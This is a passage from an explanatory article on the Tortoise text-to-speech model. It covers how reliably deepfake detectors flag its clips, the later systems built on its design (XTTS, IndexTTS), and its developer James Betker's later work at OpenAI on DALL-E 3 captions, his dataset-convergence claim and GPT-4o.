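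False alarms matter most when Tortoise clips are rare. Suppose that 1% of a collection of clips come from Tortoise and that the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. Among 10,000 clips, it correctly flags 95 of the 100 Tortoise clips and wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900. The share of flagged clips that really come from Tortoise is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.16$$

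About five out of six flags would be wrong. With 99.9% accuracy, about 91% would be correct. The detector is more useful when there is already reason to suspect a clip. If half the clips come from Tortoise, 95% accuracy makes 95% of the flags correct.

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of Tortoise-detect, but Huang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *SpeechFake*, trained a different detector to recognize Tortoise. They wanted to know whether it would learn the marks of synthetic speech or merely memorize voices. They trained AASIST, a detector with about 297,000 parameters, on 34,305 clips from 100 real speakers and 10 Tortoise voices, then tested it on different combinations of familiar and new speakers. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate when the detector is set to miss fakes as often as it wrongly flags real speech, and which would be 50% for guessing.

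| Real speakers in the test | Tortoise voices in the test | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | 0.06% |
| New | New | 0.43% |
| New | Familiar | 0.01% |
| Familiar | New | 0.64% |
| Half familiar, half new | Half familiar, half new | 0.49% |

Tortoise evidently leaves traces in its output that do not depend on the voice, so Betker's idea of a dedicated detector was sound. But at the highest error rate in the table, only about 61% of flagged clips would be from Tortoise if 1% of all clips were. The test conditions were also favourable, because Huang and colleagues did not add noise or compression and treated Tortoise as a program with a fixed set of voices. They did not test clones of new people made from reference clips, which are the main concern.

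Detectors often do much worse on kinds of fake speech that were absent from their training data. In the same study, the detector AASIST, trained on text-to-speech programs, had an error rate of 0.44% on such programs, 16.85% on systems that imitate a reference voice, and 25.66% on recordings that had only passed through a vocoder. However, its error rate was only 0.53% on commercial text-to-speech services that were also absent from its training data.

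Newer cloning systems vary even more in how reliably detectors catch them. In *RVCBench*, Jin, Liao and colleagues (2026) ran nine existing detectors on 18 open systems, using 300 real recordings and 300 clones for each system. Of the 300 clones, 200 read scam-call scripts. The median error rate across the detectors ranged from 0.67% for OZSpeech to 41.33% for Qwen3-TTS, not far from guessing. It was 5% for XTTS-v2, which takes much of its design from Tortoise, and 15.33% for IndexTTS, a later system in the same line.

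Jin and colleagues did not test Tortoise, so its place in that range is unknown. The more important problem for Tortoise-detect is that a forger can now choose among many other open systems, which Betker never designed it to recognize.

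## Later speech models and Betker's work at OpenAI

### XTTS

Coqui, which had copied Tortoise into its own library, also based a new model on the design. In *XTTS*, Casanova, Davis and colleagues (2024) wrote that their system "builds upon Tortoise". They wanted a faster, multilingual voice-cloning model, and they trained it on 16 languages.

XTTS keeps much of Betker's design. Its VQVAE has the same architecture and training procedure as his and produces the same 21.5 tokens per second. Its autoregressive model follows GPT-2 and has 443 million parameters, compared with Tortoise's 420 million. XTTS also produces sound from that model's activations instead of from the tokens. Casanova and colleagues found that decoding the tokens directly caused pronunciation errors and other faults.

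Coqui trained its own VQVAE and then an autoregressive model to match. Betker's decision to withhold his VQVAE's weights therefore did nothing to prevent XTTS, since mismatched codes are a problem only for someone who wants to reuse Betker's autoregressive model. Coqui needed only the published method and the means to train everything again. It used four Nvidia A100 data-centre cards, which is modest hardware for a company.

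Casanova and colleagues made several changes:

- After training the VQVAE, they kept only the 1,024 most frequent of its 8,192 codes, so a token carries at most 10 bits instead of 13. They reported that this made the speech more expressive, but gave no figures.
- They described each voice with 32 vectors instead of one, because a single vector weakened the cloning once training covered many languages.
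- They enlarged the text vocabulary from 256 tokens to 6,681 and converted Korean, Japanese and Chinese text to the Latin alphabet.
- They replaced the diffusion decoder and UnivNet with one network of 26 million parameters, adapted from the vocoder HiFi-GAN, which turns activations directly into a sound wave.

XTTS also has no counterpart to CLVP. Without re-ranking and diffusion, it avoids most of the work that made Tortoise slow.

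Casanova and colleagues compared the systems in English using 240 sentences and 20 speakers, with one reference clip of 3 to 8 seconds for each speaker. A speech recognizer got 0.54% of characters wrong for XTTS and 1.09% for Tortoise. A network that compares voices gave XTTS a similarity score of 0.64 and Tortoise 0.55, while real recordings scored 0.90. Having only one short clip may have put Tortoise at a disadvantage. Another network, which predicts how natural listeners would find the speech, gave Tortoise 4.09 and XTTS 4.01, a difference well within the margins of error. No human listeners compared the two in this study, but listeners in a later test by Minixhofer and colleagues found Tortoise more natural.

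Little evidence supports the claim that XTTS was the best system in most of its languages, because in 14 of the 16 it was compared only with YourTTS, an earlier model by some of the same researchers. XTTS made fewer pronunciation errors than YourTTS in every language except German and Spanish.

Casanova and colleagues also fine-tuned XTTS on eight speakers with well-known or unusual voices, using samples of about ten minutes. Fine-tuning raised the similarity score from 0.59 to 0.72 when these voices spoke other languages. Betker had tried to prevent this kind of fine-tuning, but Coqui published the XTTS weights and reported the improvement as an advantage.

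### VALL-E and the wider use of speech tokens

Casanova and colleagues called VALL-E the pioneer in using language modelling for zero-shot cloning and wrote that Tortoise "also explored" the approach. Microsoft researchers described VALL-E in January 2023, before Betker published his paper on Tortoise, but he had released the program itself about ten months before VALL-E appeared.

VALL-E also generates speech as tokens, but it uses those of Encodec, an audio compressor that represents each second of sound as 75 frames of eight codes each. The resulting 600 codes per second are about 28 times as many as Tortoise uses. They preserve more of the sound but give the language model a much longer sequence to produce. Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) wrote in *IndexTTS* that such systems are less stable and take longer to train and run.

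The two systems also handle the reference voice differently. VALL-E takes the reference clip's transcript and tokens and generates the new speech as a continuation of them, while Tortoise reduces the clip to a vector and needs no transcript. A later model that generates speech tokens with a language model may therefore not have been influenced by Tortoise, especially since DALL-E had already generated image tokens this way in 2021.

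### IndexTTS

Deng and colleagues at the Chinese video company bilibili wrote that they had built IndexTTS mainly on XTTS and Tortoise. It has the same chain of a VQVAE, an autoregressive model and a decoder that works from activations. Like Tortoise, it places the voice information before the text, which Deng and colleagues valued because a user can clone a voice into another language without supplying a transcript of the reference clip.

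They replaced the encoder for reference clips with a Conformer, a network that combines attention with convolution, and the HiFi-GAN decoder with a newer one from the vocoder BigVGAN2. They found that their encoder captured voices better than a single vector like Tortoise's and kept the voice more consistent from one run to the next. Johan Nordberg had seen a related problem in Tortoise, which switched voices in the middle of a sentence.

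Many Chinese characters have more than one pronunciation, so IndexTTS also accepts text that mixes characters with pinyin, the Latin spelling of Chinese sounds. This lets users correct mispronounced words. In a test of 2,500 sentences with ambiguous characters, the model made pronunciation errors on those characters in 465 sentences. Adding pinyin corrected 437 of them.

Deng and colleagues also found that their VQVAE used only 55% of its codes after training on 6,000 hours of speech, but nearly all of them after training on the full 34,000 hours. Even then, half of the codes accounted for more than 80% of the tokens. This uneven use may help explain why Coqui could discard seven-eighths of its codebook.

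Across four test sets, a speech recognizer got an average of 3.7% of words or characters wrong for IndexTTS, 6.0% for XTTS and 5.1% for real recordings. An error rate lower than that of real speech reflects clear pronunciation more than realism. In a listening test on 100 samples, IndexTTS averaged 4.01 out of 5 and XTTS 3.11. Deng and colleagues wrote that their system surpassed its open rivals, but two of them, CosyVoice2 and F5-TTS, scored slightly higher on an automated measure of voice similarity.

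Later versions of IndexTTS moved further from Tortoise. *IndexTTS 2.5 Technical Report* (Index Speech Team, 2026) described a language model that produces semantic tokens, which represent the words, pronunciation and rhythm but leave most of the speaker's sound to a later stage. A second network turns the tokens into a mel spectrogram using flow matching, a method related to diffusion, and a vocoder converts the spectrogram into a sound wave.

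| System | Languages | Hours of training speech | Speech tokens per second | From language model to sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tortoise | 1 | About 50,000 | 21.5 | Diffusion decoder, then UnivNet |
| XTTS | 16 | About 27,000 | 21.5 | Decoder adapted from HiFi-GAN |
| IndexTTS | 2 | 34,000 | 25 | Decoder adapted from BigVGAN2 |
| IndexTTS 2.5 | 5 | About 140,000 | 25 | Flow matching, then a vocoder |

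The figure for IndexTTS 2.5 is the sum of the hours the team listed for each language, although the team gave the total as about 100,000.

IndexTTS 2.5 is closer to Tortoise in overall structure than XTTS is because, like Tortoise, it has a separate stage that generates a spectrogram from noise. The Index Speech Team called this the dominant pattern in current zero-shot systems. The resemblance does not show that the field copied Betker. In its introduction, the team traces the approach to VALL-E and does not name Tortoise, so the clearest link between IndexTTS 2.5 and Tortoise is the first IndexTTS.

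Tortoise compares candidates every time someone uses it, whereas IndexTTS 2.5 does so only in training, which takes less computation. In a final round of training, its language model generates four versions of each sentence. A speech recognizer and a voice-comparison network score them, and the training makes the better versions more likely. This training reduced the average word error rate from 6.75% to 6.00%.

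Current speech models are closely matched. In the team's own tests across five languages, Fish Audio S2 Pro had a slightly lower average error rate than IndexTTS 2.5, at 5.94%, but IndexTTS 2.5 imitated voices better, with a similarity score of 73.6 against 64.5. Moss-TTS 1.5, which has ten times as many parameters as IndexTTS 2.5, had an error rate of 9.40% and a similarity score of 68.6. Much of its disadvantage came from Arabic and Japanese, and it was nearly level with IndexTTS 2.5 in English.

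### Betker's defence of OpenAI

Betker had left for OpenAI long before these systems appeared. In his October 2022 announcement, he wrote that he had taken a job as a research engineer and would have "a couple hundred GPUs", compared with the eight he had used to train Tortoise. By June 2023 he had been there for almost a year, so he must have started around the summer of 2022, shortly after that spring's last Tortoise update.

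Most people Betker told about the job rolled their eyes at the company's name, and he spent much of the post defending OpenAI against the charge that it was not open. He argued that its critics were building on its work. Besides Tortoise, he cited Stable Diffusion, an open image generator that used OpenAI's CLIP to process prompts. Stable Diffusion's method resembled that of GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI model. Parts of its code also looked to him as if OpenAI's code had inspired them, though he acknowledged that he was inferring this from the public code.

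Betker gave two reasons why OpenAI kept so much closed. The first was that turning a research model into a usable public program takes time, and researchers received little thanks from an open-source community that had become "quite hostile". The second was safety, which he said drove many of the decisions. He knew this would make him sound like a "corporate shill". But he also wrote that the lead researcher's "whim" largely determined whether a project became a product or open source, which suggests that safety was often only one consideration.

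Betker thought other laboratories handled risks worse than he did. Some published papers but no code, so nobody could properly question the ethics of their systems. Others avoided generative models or worked in complete secrecy. He asked readers to imagine that Cellebrite, which sells phone-hacking tools to police, had secretly developed Tortoise, and called the idea "terrifying".

Betker had given a similar reason for releasing Tortoise, but anyone could download and run that model, unlike the closed releases he was now defending.

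In the same post, he wrote that people could now "have a good laugh" at the safety concerns over GPT-2. OpenAI had held back the largest version of that model for most of 2019 because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. The remark was in tension with Betker's own precaution, since he was still withholding the VQVAE, although the cases differ because a cloned voice can impersonate a particular person. His joke still shows that a developer's fears about a release can soon look exaggerated, even to someone who takes such fears seriously.

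He also said he intended to open-source some of his OpenAI projects and that colleagues strongly supported the idea.

### Better captions for DALL-E 3

Betker's first large project at OpenAI was DALL-E 3, an image generator the company released in September 2023. On his blog, he called it a "labor of love" that had taken him, Aditya Ramesh and Gabriel Goh a little over a year. He is the first author of the accompanying paper, which marks him and three others as equal contributors.

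In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues tried to explain why image generators often ignored parts of a prompt. They blamed the captions in the training data. Captions from the internet tend to name the main subject and leave out the background, the number and position of objects, and any visible writing. Some are advertisements or jokes with little connection to the picture.

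The remedy was a model that writes new captions. It works like a language model but also receives F(i), a vector that CLIP computes from the image i. Leaving out one minor term, training maximizes

$$L(t, i) = \sum_j \log P(t_j \mid t_{j-k}, \dots, t_{j-1}, F(i))$$

where t_j is the j-th token of the caption and k is the number of earlier tokens the model can use. Betker and colleagues fine-tuned one version on short captions of the main subject and another on long descriptions that included surroundings, colours, style and text. They then ran both on every image in the data set.

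Betker had done something similar for Tortoise, when he used a speech recognizer to write the training transcripts.

To measure the effect, Betker and colleagues trained three identical image models on the same pictures. One used only the original captions, one used 95% short synthetic captions and one used 95% long synthetic captions. Each model trained on about a billion images, counting repeats, and then generated 50,000 pictures. The researchers used CLIP to score how well each picture matched its caption. Both models trained with synthetic captions scored slightly higher than the baseline when their pictures were scored against the original captions, and much higher against the long synthetic ones. The smaller gain is more convincing, because the captioner receives its image information from CLIP, so its captions may favour details that CLIP captures.

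Further trials with 65%, 80%, 90% and 95% synthetic captions gave the best results at 95%, the share used for DALL-E 3. Training on these captions suited the model to long descriptions, but people usually type short prompts, so OpenAI used its language model GPT-4 to expand them first.

Betker and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 that can interpret images to score pictures generated from Drawbench, a set of difficult prompts. It rated 70.4% of DALL-E 3's pictures correct, compared with 49.0% for DALL-E 2 and 46.9% for Stable Diffusion XL. With expanded prompts, DALL-E 3 reached 81.0% and neither of the other models exceeded 53%. The researchers found that GPT-4's scoring was no better than chance on some tasks, such as counting objects, so they also used human raters, who preferred DALL-E 3 as well.

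DALL-E 3 was unreliable with phrases such as "to the left of" because the captioner often got positions wrong. The captioner also invented species names for plants and birds, so DALL-E 3 was poor at drawing particular species.

The paper does not explain how OpenAI trained and implemented DALL-E 3 itself. A year earlier, Betker had criticized laboratories that publish papers without code. OpenAI did publish its test images and prompts and let the public use the model, so outsiders could at least examine its output.

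### Does the data set determine everything?

While working on DALL-E 3, Betker (2023) made a much broader claim about data in *The "it" in AI models is the dataset*. After training many generative models, he had noticed how similar their results were. He argued that "pretty much every model" trained on the same data converges to the same point, given enough weights and training time. He wrote that diffusion models with different architectures produce the same images, and so do autoregressive models. He concluded that the data set alone determines a model's behaviour, and that architecture and training settings affect only how efficiently computing power brings the model closer to the data. In his view, a name like ChatGPT or Claude refers to a data set, not a set of weights.

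This claim has a sound basis, because a generative model learns to reproduce the distribution of its training examples, and two models that did so perfectly would behave alike whatever their design. The captioning experiment also fits, since changing only the captions improved otherwise identical models. But Betker's post contains no measurements, and the experiment did not test whether different architectures converge.

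Design can matter a great deal in real models because their size and training time are limited. Casanova and colleagues trained YourTTS and XTTS on the same 16-language data set, and the average character error rate was 4.8% for YourTTS and 2.1% for XTTS. Betker could defend the claim about the limit by replying that YourTTS was too small or needed more training, but he would then be conceding that the data set does not determine how a model performs in practice.

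Betker and colleagues suspected that DALL-E 3 misspelled words because the network that processed its prompts received whole words as single tokens, which discarded information about their letters. They also found that a new decoder markedly improved faces and text. In a footnote, they warned against attributing DALL-E 3's advantage over other systems to synthetic captions alone, because it had many other improvements that they had lacked the time and computing power to test separately.

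The strongest objection is that some training has no fixed data set to imitate. When the Index Speech Team rewarded its model for clear speech and a close match to the reference voice, the model learned from scores on its own output. A different reward could have produced different behaviour from the same prompts. Developers use similar methods to train chatbots, including those Betker named. One could count the model's output and scores as part of the data set, but then "data set" would cover most of the training process and the claim would explain much less.

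Betker's claim is best read as a rule of thumb for large models that learn by imitation. Once a design is good enough, better data may help more than further changes to the network. His work on Tortoise supports only a modest version of this, because he credited the largest improvement in its diffusion decoder to a change in its input rather than to more data.

### GPT-4o and later work

Betker returned to speech in mid-2023. In *GPT-4o*, Betker (2024) recalled joining the project with Alexis Conneau to scale up speech models and build an "AudioLM". The name comes from an earlier Google system that treats sound much as a language model treats text. OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024 as a model that could hold spoken conversations. Betker wrote that, for the first time, talking to a computer program felt better than typing to it.

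In the system card, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4o, Hurst, Lerer and colleagues (2024) list Betker among the leads for audio pre-training and audio post-training, the early and late stages of teaching the model to handle sound. They also list him among the leads for image generation, data infrastructure and decoders. The credits show that Tortoise's developer helped lead OpenAI's speech work, but they do not show that GPT-4o reuses Tortoise's design.

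He also worked on the image generator that OpenAI added to GPT-4o in March 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) lists him under "Core Research". It is unclear whether he still worked at OpenAI in late 2026.
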